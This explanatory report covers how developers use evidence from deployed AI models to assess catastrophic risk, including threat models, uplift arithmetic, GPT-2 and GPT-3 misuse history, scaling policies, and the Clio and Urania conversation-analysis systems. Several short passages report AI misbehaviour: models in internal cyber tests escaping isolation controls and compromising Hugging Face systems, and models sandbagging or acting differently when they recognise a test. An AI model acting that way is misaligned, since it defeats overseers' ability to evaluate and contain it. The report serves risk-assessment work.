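# Using evidence from deployed AI models to assess frontier AI risk

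## What usage evidence is and what risk assessment needs from it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, explain laboratory work and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so their developers try to determine whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. The usual worries are large cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that people can no longer control. Laws in California and New York define catastrophic risks as those that contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

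Developers judge frontier AI risks mainly by testing a model before release. After release, they also have its production traffic, meaning the real conversations and tasks it handles. Usage evidence is anything people learn from a model in actual use. Its main forms are aggregate analysis of what users do, threat-intelligence reports on malicious users, and incident data.

### From threat model to safeguard

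Most developers follow the same four steps, which they set out in published safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical, though its wording may change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model neared the highest cyber threshold. We can see how the steps fit together in the case of a novice who wants to break into a small firm's network, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

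The developer begins with a threat model, a description of who could cause harm with a model, by what steps, and which step the model makes easier. In cybersecurity, the term means listing the threats to a system, while AI developers often use it for the threats the system poses to everyone else (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Here the person is an amateur, and the steps might be to trick an employee into opening an email, write a malicious program, spread it through the network and collect the money.

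All four steps have to work, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the novice has an even chance at three of the steps but only a 2% chance of writing a program that runs. The attack then succeeds 0.25% of the time. A model that writes flawless emails doubles that to 0.5%. A model that gives the novice an even chance with the program raises it to 6.25%, 25 times the original chance. Programming is the bottleneck, and a developer with a good threat model would know to test how much the model helps with it.

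Capability evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, describes three common approaches in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The one that takes the least work is to compare the model's scores with those of an older model that the company already considers safe. If the new model does worse across the board, the developer can stop there. Otherwise, it can test the bottleneck in an attack directly, by asking the model for a working malicious program, or simulate the whole attack on a practice network. Developers can use ready-made tests for this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) relied on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws.

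Developers want to know a model's uplift, which is how much more a person can do with it than with the other tools available. A high score does not show this, because the novice might have done just as well with a search engine. A randomised trial measures uplift directly. In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together imitate a way of building viruses from genetic material. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The difference between the groups measures the uplift from the models' raw ability, without protections.

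The developer then compares its results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger protections. OpenAI's 2025 "High" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. A model that explains a published software flaw to our novice falls short of that threshold, but one that runs the ransom attack from start to finish may well meet it. The comparison takes judgement, and OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for regulators, that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

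When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must add safeguards, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit harmful use. A classifier, a smaller automated system that flags or blocks certain kinds of requests or answers, might stop the request for a malicious program. The company might also ban the account or restrict the model's strongest hacking abilities to security professionals it has vetted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists monitoring alongside blocking. Some safeguards are also a source of evidence, because the alert that stops the novice gives investigators a record of the attempt.

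### Three kinds of usage evidence

In aggregate usage analysis, the developer or another company that hosts the model uses software to count the kinds of task in a large sample of production traffic. Anthropic's Clio, for example, groups conversations by topic without staff having to read them. Each record contains a short description (such as "find flaws in a web application"), a count of conversations, and perhaps a region or an industry, but does not show individual users. This analysis is best suited to measuring prevalence, the share of conversations or model turns in which a given behaviour occurs. If 40 conversations in a sample of 100,000 ask for phishing emails, the prevalence is 0.04%. Analysts can track prevalence from month to month, but they can easily miss a careful attacker whose questions each look ordinary.

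Threat intelligence is the investigation of who malicious actors are, how they work and what they use the model for. Developers' own investigators do much of it, often beginning with a classifier alert or a tip from another company. In our example, the resulting case file would link the novice's accounts, list the requests and the answers, record whether the program ever reached a victim, and end with the date of the ban. Such a file can show that the kind of person described in the threat model exists and which step they wanted help with. Case files leave out anyone who went unnoticed, so a count of cases gives only a minimum for the true number.

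An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Developers, governments and volunteers collect records of incidents, usually short accounts of what happened, when, with which system and to whom. Incidents can happen in tests as well as in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one from the company's internal cybersecurity tests, in which models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Incident records are the best evidence of what has gone wrong and how badly, but they are poor evidence of how often things go wrong. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the public databases depend on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract attention over the most probable or most severe ones.

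Policy researchers usually sort the same material by who holds it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides post-deployment information into three classes. Model integration and usage information covers which application companies build on a model and how heavily each industry or region uses it. The companies that host models usually have this. Application usage information covers what people use a particular product for, such as screening job applicants or therapy, and the company that makes the product usually has it. Impact and incident information covers harms, near misses and wider social effects, and much of it comes from surveys, public statistics and the press.

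Aggregate analysis can fall into either of the first two classes, a case file on a banned user belongs mostly in the second, and incident data make up part of the third. The advantage of the Stein scheme is that it shows where evidence is missing. OpenAI can see a great deal of what happens on ChatGPT because it is the developer, host and application provider. When another company builds a product on OpenAI's model, that company knows its users and expects OpenAI to respect their privacy. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their conversations. If our novice downloads an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy, and runs it on a home computer, nobody has a log of the conversations.

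Ziosi and colleagues use the same three classes in 2026 and find all of them in a poor state. They say integration data is limited and often pieced together from surveys and voluntary reports, application data is inconsistent and rarely standardised, and incident databases are voluntary and hard to combine. The problems with incident data matter most for catastrophic risk. A developer learns little about its model from a report that criminals encrypted a hospital's files unless someone can connect the attack to the conversations behind it. Stein and colleagues argue that governments should push for such links.

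### The arithmetic of misuse

Murray and colleagues have a basic complaint about the four-step routine. It measures ability and then prescribes safeguards, but nobody measures the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard has reduced it. Their remedy, like that of Anterola and colleagues, is to break risk into factors. In its simplest form:

added harm per year = N × (P₁ − P₀) × H

N is the number of people who try in a year, P₁ the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model, P₀ the chance that it succeeds with other tools, and H the harm from one success. The uplift is P₁ − P₀. For the ransom attack, P₀ was 0.25% and P₁ was 6.25%. If 1,000 novices try each year and each success costs the victim $50,000, the model adds 60 successful attacks and $3 million of harm a year.

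This version assumes that the same people would have tried anyway. Anterola and colleagues use a more general one, which subtracts the whole product without AI from the whole product with AI, so that every factor can change. If the model's help leads another 500 novices to try, the added harm rises to about $4.6 million, though the model is no more capable than before. Murray and colleagues separate the two effects, calling a rise in the chance of success "efficacy uplift" and a rise in the number of attacks "volume uplift".

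Randomised trials measure P₁ − P₀, and benchmark scores give a rougher indication of it. Both match real attacks only loosely, because a practice network has no police or alert security team. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) deals with this by separating whether a person could make a virus in a laboratory from whether they could do so in the world without being caught. Safeguards complicate P₁ further. In the uplift model in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the chance of success depends on how long an attacker keeps trying, and the model uses professional testers to estimate the effort needed to get dangerous requests past the protections. Only evidence from real attackers can show whether they are as patient as the testers.

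Testing a model can't show how many people will try to misuse it (N). Developers need real-world evidence for that, and there isn't much. Attackers publish little beyond their successes, as Murray and colleagues note, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one ransomware scenario, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities of success. Yet quantities seem to matter, since no single factor was the main driver of the added risk across nine kinds of attack. (Most of these estimates came from language models standing in for experts, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.) The evidence is even thinner for bioterrorism. Righetti guesses that 0.03 in every million science graduates would try to make an epidemic virus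 in a given year, rates the evidence for that parameter as low, and suggests that national security agencies may hold better data. Threat intelligence can at least provide a lower bound on N, by counting the people whom investigators caught.

H also has to be estimated from real-world data, and the records can be badly incomplete. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues compare those losses with an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Some of the gap exists because the larger figure is global and includes spending on defence, but a developer who relied on complaints alone would still start from a baseline that is far too low.

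Usage evidence can also help check the whole risk calculation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and actual yearly damage does not change, its builders know to look for a mistake. They concede that data on harm directly traceable to AI are still too scarce for much checking. Real cases can help earlier, in choosing what to model. The same paper describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who used more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks to pick representative scenarios before asking experts which steps cost attackers the most.

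### Two questions

The rest of the subject depends on what developers can learn from use that they miss in tests, and what they can learn from tests but not from use.

A test covers only what its designers thought of, whereas users combine a model with other software, find purposes that nobody listed and keep using it for months. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may turn out to do in real use. It also considers monitoring after release a better response to influence operations than evaluation before release. Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise, or its tendency to say, that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test may behave differently with a customer. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists deliberate underperformance in tests, or "sandbagging", among the abilities it studies.

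The second question matters most for harms that have never happened. OpenAI says in the same framework that past deployments are an important source on existing risks, but that new kinds of severe harm may call for strong safeguards before anyone has seen a case. Righetti's figures show why waiting for a case would be a bad plan. He puts the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 0.15% today, and at 1.0% if AI could both coach science graduates through the laboratory work and help them plan the attack. Both figures are very uncertain. At face value, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic is about 98.5% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one, so ten years without one would hardly help anyone tell which rate was right. Righetti instead uses experiments to define the two AI abilities: a three-month laboratory trial and a two-week planning exercise.

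## Early deployments and the turn to testing before release, 2019 to 2023

### GPT-2 and the search for misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many topics, but declined to release the full model. GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI still worried that people might misuse it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement, listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing emails as possible misuses. OpenAI released a much smaller version for researchers. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

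By May OpenAI had adopted a plan it called staged release. It would publish a family of models from the smallest up, leaving time between releases to study the effects of each model and to use that experience as evidence about the next. The smallest had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. With the August release, OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million version could still change its plans for the largest one.

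That evidence was hard to collect because anyone could download the released versions and run them privately, so OpenAI had no production traffic to examine. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI instead sorted possible attackers into three tiers: people with little skill or money, people who could program well enough to build something like a spam tool, and "advanced persistent threats", the well-funded groups that often work for states. OpenAI then monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment before.

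The researchers found that some forum users had discussed misusing GPT-2. They attributed this discussion to press coverage of the announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. Only a few had stated explicit plans, and nobody was clearly sharing malicious code. By November, some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the researchers had seen no one write code to do so. They concluded that the threat from less skilled groups was less immediate than OpenAI had thought. This is an early case of a developer revising a threat model based on evidence gathered after release.

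The finding deserves limited weight because, as the researchers acknowledge, states, unlike amateurs, don't plan in public. The search therefore worked best on the people who could do the least damage. Solaiman and colleagues thought advanced groups were the most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2, but said that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to tracking them. They also knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

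Meanwhile, outside partners studied how GPT-2 could be misused before anyone had seen such misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and got usable propaganda for each. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. In an early form of reasoning about uplift, OpenAI said the small difference between the last two scores made it more inclined to release the full model, since a propagandist would gain little over the version already public.

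OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, though it had said in August that a system in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of both human and machine-written posts. It flags 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flags are false. A platform with this tool alone could hardly have estimated how much GPT-2 text it was hosting. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse" in November partly because nobody had a good way to look for it.

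By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, said he would publish his copy in defiance of the company but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, according to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the replications had made the withholding moot, but Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release a useful experiment.

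### What GPT-3's users did

Solaiman and colleagues had warned that an easy public interface for producing text at scale would let unskilled people misuse language models. In June 2020 OpenAI opened such an interface, an API that let developers send text to its next model, GPT-3, and get a response. Because GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's own computers, the company could review what customers planned to build, limit how much text they produced and investigate abuse directly. This gave it the evidence it had lacked with GPT-2.

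In 2022 OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*. The company had expected influence operations, meaning covert campaigns to sway public opinion, and had built its guidelines and detection systems around misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its programming model. It had since stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had not foreseen some of the abuses and had underestimated how common others would be.

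OpenAI changed its threat model for influence operations after testing it with real customers. Earlier operations had paid people to write long misleading articles, so the company assumed that long text was the danger and capped the length of GPT-3's answers. It then ran a small pilot study of longer answers and found that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The company came to believe that short posts, which amplify misleading material or make it look popular, might be the greater risk.

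OpenAI found that academic safety tests often missed the problems it saw in practice. Some used multiple-choice questions, while customers asked the model to write, and many used prompts in a style that customers rarely used. Few covered outputs such as erotic content, which the company had found correlated with misuse. So it built its own tests for toxic text, along with classifiers for hate speech, harassment, self-harm and other banned content. It also used these classifiers to filter later training data. It admitted that it had been slow to act on some abuses because it had no clear policy on them.

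OpenAI gave no total to compare with its "hundreds" of abusers, so nobody outside the company could work out how common any abuse was. It said only that it was exploring ways to share statistics. It reported finding other abuses that its first risk assessments had treated as less prominent, but it did not say that influence operations were rare. A careful propagandist would in any case be harder to catch than someone selling dubious medical products.

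### The argument for learning from use

OpenAI built a general doctrine on this experience, which it calls iterative deployment. The idea is to release successively more powerful systems, watch what happens, and use the lessons to make the next one safer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, the company applied this doctrine to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that planning without real-world experience was unreliable, because what seems right in theory often plays out strangely in practice and most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. The best approach, it said, was "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

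Gradual deployment was also meant to give people and governments time to experience powerful systems, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. Holding everything back until the end of development would leave the world with one chance to get it right, which was the situation OpenAI most wanted to avoid. The company said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment, such as empowering malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits.

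OpenAI later explained in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the value of evidence from deployment depends on whether AI progress is smooth. If AI advances continuously, the current model is a good guide to the next and deployment helps safety, but if ability jumps suddenly, lessons from weak models may not carry over. OpenAI linked its early caution over GPT-2 to the second view, under which exaggerated care makes sense as practice for a sudden leap.

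Miles Brundage, who had helped decide how to release GPT-2 and later led OpenAI's policy research, publicly objected to this history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, since OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He was more worried that if OpenAI treated past caution as a mistake, it might come to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it held anything back. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and small changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ greatly from anything already in use.

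### Measuring danger first

Learning by releasing assumes that the mistakes are survivable. OpenAI could discover miracle-pill spam, write a rule against it and carry on. But if the first clear sign that a model can help build a biological weapon is an epidemic, the developer learns of the danger too late. Years without an incident beforehand would also be weak evidence of safety, as Righetti's figures showed. Anyone who accepts this needs a way to find such dangers before release.

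*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023) proposed a way to assess whether a model could cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The team came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups. They recommended that developers test whether a model had the abilities needed for such harm, for example in hacking, deception or acquiring weapons, and separately whether it was inclined to use them harmfully. As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it acted against its developers' wishes. Developers can apply this rule without estimating how many people will attempt misuse, which is the hardest part of misuse risk to estimate.

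They also wanted testing to start early, on smaller experimental models and at intervals during training, because a sufficiently capable and badly behaved model might be dangerous even in a restricted release. But they didn't think testing could replace experience, and they asked developers to monitor models after release and design new tests based on what they saw. On this view, developers use test results to decide whether to release a model, and evidence from its use to correct the tests.

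Anthropic made the argument company policy in September 2023 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, developed with help from ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. The policy's safety levels were modeled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at AI Safety Level 2, for systems that showed early signs of dangerous abilities without adding much real risk. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to become too dangerous for the protections in place.

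The policy included a margin for error. Anthropic would test for warning signs every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. If the trigger were at 1 unit and the danger at 6, a model tested just below the trigger would be tested again by just under 4 units, leaving room to stop.

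Experience after release had a smaller place in this scheme. If testers had failed to draw out a model's full ability, and it emerged after release that the model could pass the dangerous-ability tests, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. For Level 3 models it would keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days to help in an emergency, and it would exchange information about incidents with other developers. These provisions covered the response to a failure, but did not cover how a pattern of minor misuse should change the company's view of what Level 3 danger looks like.

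OpenAI published its version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December. Earlier that month its head of preparedness, Mądry (2023), told a US Senate forum in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* that iterative deployment had driven much of the company's understanding of safety, and that it now wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios of catastrophe with measurements and forecasts. The framework included both ideas. It graded models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below to be released, and high or below to be developed further. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that it wanted to develop the science of these measurements before it was first needed.

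OpenAI's framework gave usage evidence a formal role. The company planned to monitor real misuse to update its tests, and to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophe that nobody had yet listed. The framework also includes a made-up scorecard to illustrate how grading might work. Only one of the scorecard's many sample entries comes from real use. It falls in the persuasion category and covers the share of users who use the model for political persuasion and whether any electoral campaigns rely on it. The biological and cyber entries are all tests. This division makes sense because political persuasion, unlike a biological attack, is common enough to count among users.

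OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, and Anthropic acknowledged disagreement about the threat models behind its biological tests. This uncertainty is the weak point of testing before release. OpenAI learned that its limit on text length was useless by observing customers with and without it. A threshold for bioweapons gets no such check, so a badly placed one could stay in force for years. Both companies have since rewritten their policies, OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic most recently in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2026.

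### The system-safety reply

Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out two kinds of risk: failures by models that do important jobs incompetently, and harms that depend heavily on wider social, political and economic forces. Another group of researchers thinks safety work should start with how a system fits into its surroundings, because many failures arise there.

Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe first presented *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* in 2020. The title refers to a 2016 paper that had sorted AI accidents into technical problems, such as a system that exploits a loophole in its goal. Raji and Dobbe compared those categories with real failures of deployed systems. The categories explained part of what had gone wrong, but a full explanation also had to cover the people and institutions around the system. For a threat model, a case file should therefore record the model's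 answers, what product the model was part of, who was supposed to be checking it and why they missed the problem. Otherwise the developer may retrain the model when the fault was in how a customer used it.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, offers a more general theory in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which treats safety as a problem of control. A pilot, manager or piece of software that controls a process works from a model of it, and many accidents happen when that model no longer matches reality. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, although every component may have worked as designed. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the software mistook a signal from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

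On Leveson's account, an AI developer is also a controller. Its threat model is its understanding of the process, its safeguards are its controls, and usage evidence is the feedback that keeps that understanding accurate. OpenAI's cap on text length, for example, worked as designed but was based on a mistaken threat model. After an incident, the developer should therefore not only block the particular request but also ask which belief about users or safeguards was false, and why its monitoring had not corrected that belief sooner. Engineers can use Leveson's approach before any accident, by listing the ways a control could be missing, mistimed or harmful and checking whether they would notice. That makes it useful for catastrophes as well, although the list is limited by what the engineers can imagine.

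In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI systems at three layers. The capability layer covers what a model produces, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on institutions and society once many people use it. To evaluate misinformation, a developer would measure how often the model writes falsehoods, whether readers believe them, and whether public trust or debate suffers. Most of the evaluations they found were in the capability layer.

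The GPT-2 work had already produced some evidence about the second layer, since Cornell's credibility scores measured readers' reactions, but OpenAI had little evidence about the third. A developer that updates a threat model for propaganda needs to know which layer its new evidence belongs to. Greater model fluency changes the estimate for writing the article, and a survey of readers changes the estimate for persuading them, but neither shows whether a campaign would change an election. To assess that, the developer needs data from platforms, polls and governments that its own logs don't contain.

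## How developers analyse conversations without reading them, 2024 to 2026

Even a developer's own logs are hard to use as evidence, because people send AI models millions of messages a day, far more than any staff could read, and many contain private information such as medical histories, business plans or family quarrels. In December 2024 Anthropic published Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations"), a system designed to address both problems. Anthropic's model, Claude, reads the conversations, and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) presented the system in *Clio* as a complement to testing before release.

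### From conversation to category

An analyst starts with a sample of production traffic, such as a million random conversations from Claude's consumer website. Clio extracts "facets", or attributes, from each conversation. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, a small, cheap version of Claude reads the conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants, in at most two sentences. It is instructed to leave out names, places, contact details and all proper nouns.

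Tamkin and colleagues illustrate this with WildChat, a public collection of a million chats with OpenAI's models. One user asked how to make a father character for a modified version of Minecraft. Claude summarised this as a request for help creating a father character in a Minecraft mod, keeping the word "Minecraft" despite the ban on proper nouns. That slip is harmless, but it's a good reason not to rely on this step alone.

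Next, Clio turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar requests get similar numbers. K-means, a standard method, then sorts the lists into groups. It places a chosen number of centres among them, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The Minecraft request went into a group about video game development. Clio then discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.

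A larger version of Claude writes a short title and a two-sentence description for each remaining group. It reads 50 random summaries from the group and the 50 closest summaries outside it, so that the description captures what sets the group apart. It is also instructed to omit private information, and Claude then checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain some. Finally, Claude sorts thousands of groups into broader categories, and those into broader ones again, until an analyst can start from a few dozen headings and work down. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the whole process costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

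### Accuracy and privacy

Anthropic's staff compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries by hand, 100 chosen at random and 100 flagged by safety systems, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. Staff also checked 5,904 group assignments by hand and found that about 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong in their group.

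The researchers also tested the whole system on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, whose topics they knew in advance. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of invented harmful conversations with 18 categories, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid harmful material, which also made the invented conversations worse, and part to overlapping categories. The 84% figure is more relevant to risk assessment, but it may still overstate Clio's performance, because each category held about a thousand conversations on average, while the most dangerous uses of a model are likely to be very rare.

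For the privacy audit, Claude rated text from 1 (could identify one person) to 5 (identifies nobody), with 3 meaning that the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Across 5,000 real conversations, about 10% of the raw text scored 1 or 2. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and no group description scored below 4. Because Claude was checking its own output, the researchers tested it as an auditor on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details, and it classified 98% correctly.

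### Three uses in safety work

Anthropic runs a different version of Clio to enforce its rules. It skips the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and its results can be linked to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results, and the company does not automatically ban anyone based on a Clio group.

One use is to find coordinated abuse. Clio turned up a large group of conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Staff investigated the accounts, found an automated network producing spam, and removed it. A simple search for repeated text would have missed some of the abuse, because the wording varied while the meaning stayed the same.

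Anthropic also uses Clio to watch for unforeseen uses when it launches something new. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop. It did not expect its earlier risk testing to have covered everything, so it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was using a computer. The safety team adjusted its safeguards and acted against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues do not list the unexpected uses the team found, so this case is weaker evidence for the method than the spam network case.

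The third use is to check classifiers. Claude scored a sample of 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared each group's average score with how often the existing classifiers had flagged it. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the researchers looked for mistakes where they didn't. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their own résumés, probably because résumés are full of personal details and the rules forbid tracking people. They had also missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. This comparison can't expose errors that Claude and the classifiers share, such as both rating a dangerous conversation as harmless.

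### Fixed questions at OpenAI

OpenAI has taken a simpler approach. It decides on the categories first and has a model sort messages into them. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues published its scheme in 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) describes 24 topics, plus a label for whether the user is asking for information, getting something done or expressing themselves. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reprints some sorting prompts. Under one prompt, the model answers 1 if a message is probably part of someone's job, such as a request to rewrite a complaint to human resources, and 0 if it is more like "does ice reduce pimples?". Because the output is a number, it contains no description that could leak a private detail.

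OpenAI can also link these labels to other information about the same user. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers ran automated classifiers over conversations from heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and from a random comparison group, with no human reading them. They then used an account identifier to match the heavy users' results to their survey answers, which would not be possible with only anonymous descriptions of groups.

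Fixed categories are good for counting because every message gets the same question, so the answers can be compared from month to month. But a classifier can't identify a use that isn't on its list. The 2026 study of ChatGPT showed this limitation in conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It used OpenAI's categories alongside a program that finds topics without a list, and the uses specific to each country appeared in the program's results. A new kind of misuse could go unnoticed for the same reason.

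### Adding noise at Google

Google's Urania system is closer to Clio but tries to offer a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which means that the published results would be nearly as likely whether or not any one conversation was in the data. Analysts achieve this by adding random noise to their counts. A number called epsilon (ε) limits how much the results can depend on one conversation, and smaller values mean more noise and better protection.

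Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) objected in *Urania* that Clio's privacy depends on how well a model follows its instructions, which may change between versions. Their system groups conversations using noisy k-means, adds noise to the group sizes, and drops groups that seem too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes a description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversations. A person's name in a conversation therefore cannot reach the description.

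This protection removes much of the detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on the same public conversations. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania captured 72% of the copy's topics. At the strictest, it captured 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The researchers could not tell which topics disappeared first, but suspected that the noise excludes certain kinds of conversation. AI judges preferred Urania's descriptions 62% to 70% of the time, although they rated both systems' descriptions below 1.4 out of 5 on average.

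The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. A result can be at most e^ε times as likely with a given conversation in the data as without it, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. Urania's total ε, including the keyword list, is about 5 at the strictest setting, which allows a factor of 148, and about 17 at the loosest, which allows a factor of 24 million. These are worst-case limits, and actual leakage is probably much smaller, but the setting that kept most of the topics gives almost no formal protection. The guarantee also applies to single conversations, so someone with hundreds of them gets less protection. Google still considers the approach good enough for research on its own users, and describes Urania as one of its methods in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026).

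### Measuring risks in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and was using it to estimate how common specific risks were. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on the consumer app were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, and requests that broke the company's election rules about 0.002%.

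The last figure amounts to about five conversations at most. With a count of five, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the measured rate to more than twice it. Sorting errors could also account for the whole figure if just one harmless conversation in 50,000 was mistakenly flagged. The result is good evidence that open requests to break the election rules were rare on the consumer app that week, but not that disguised requests were rare.

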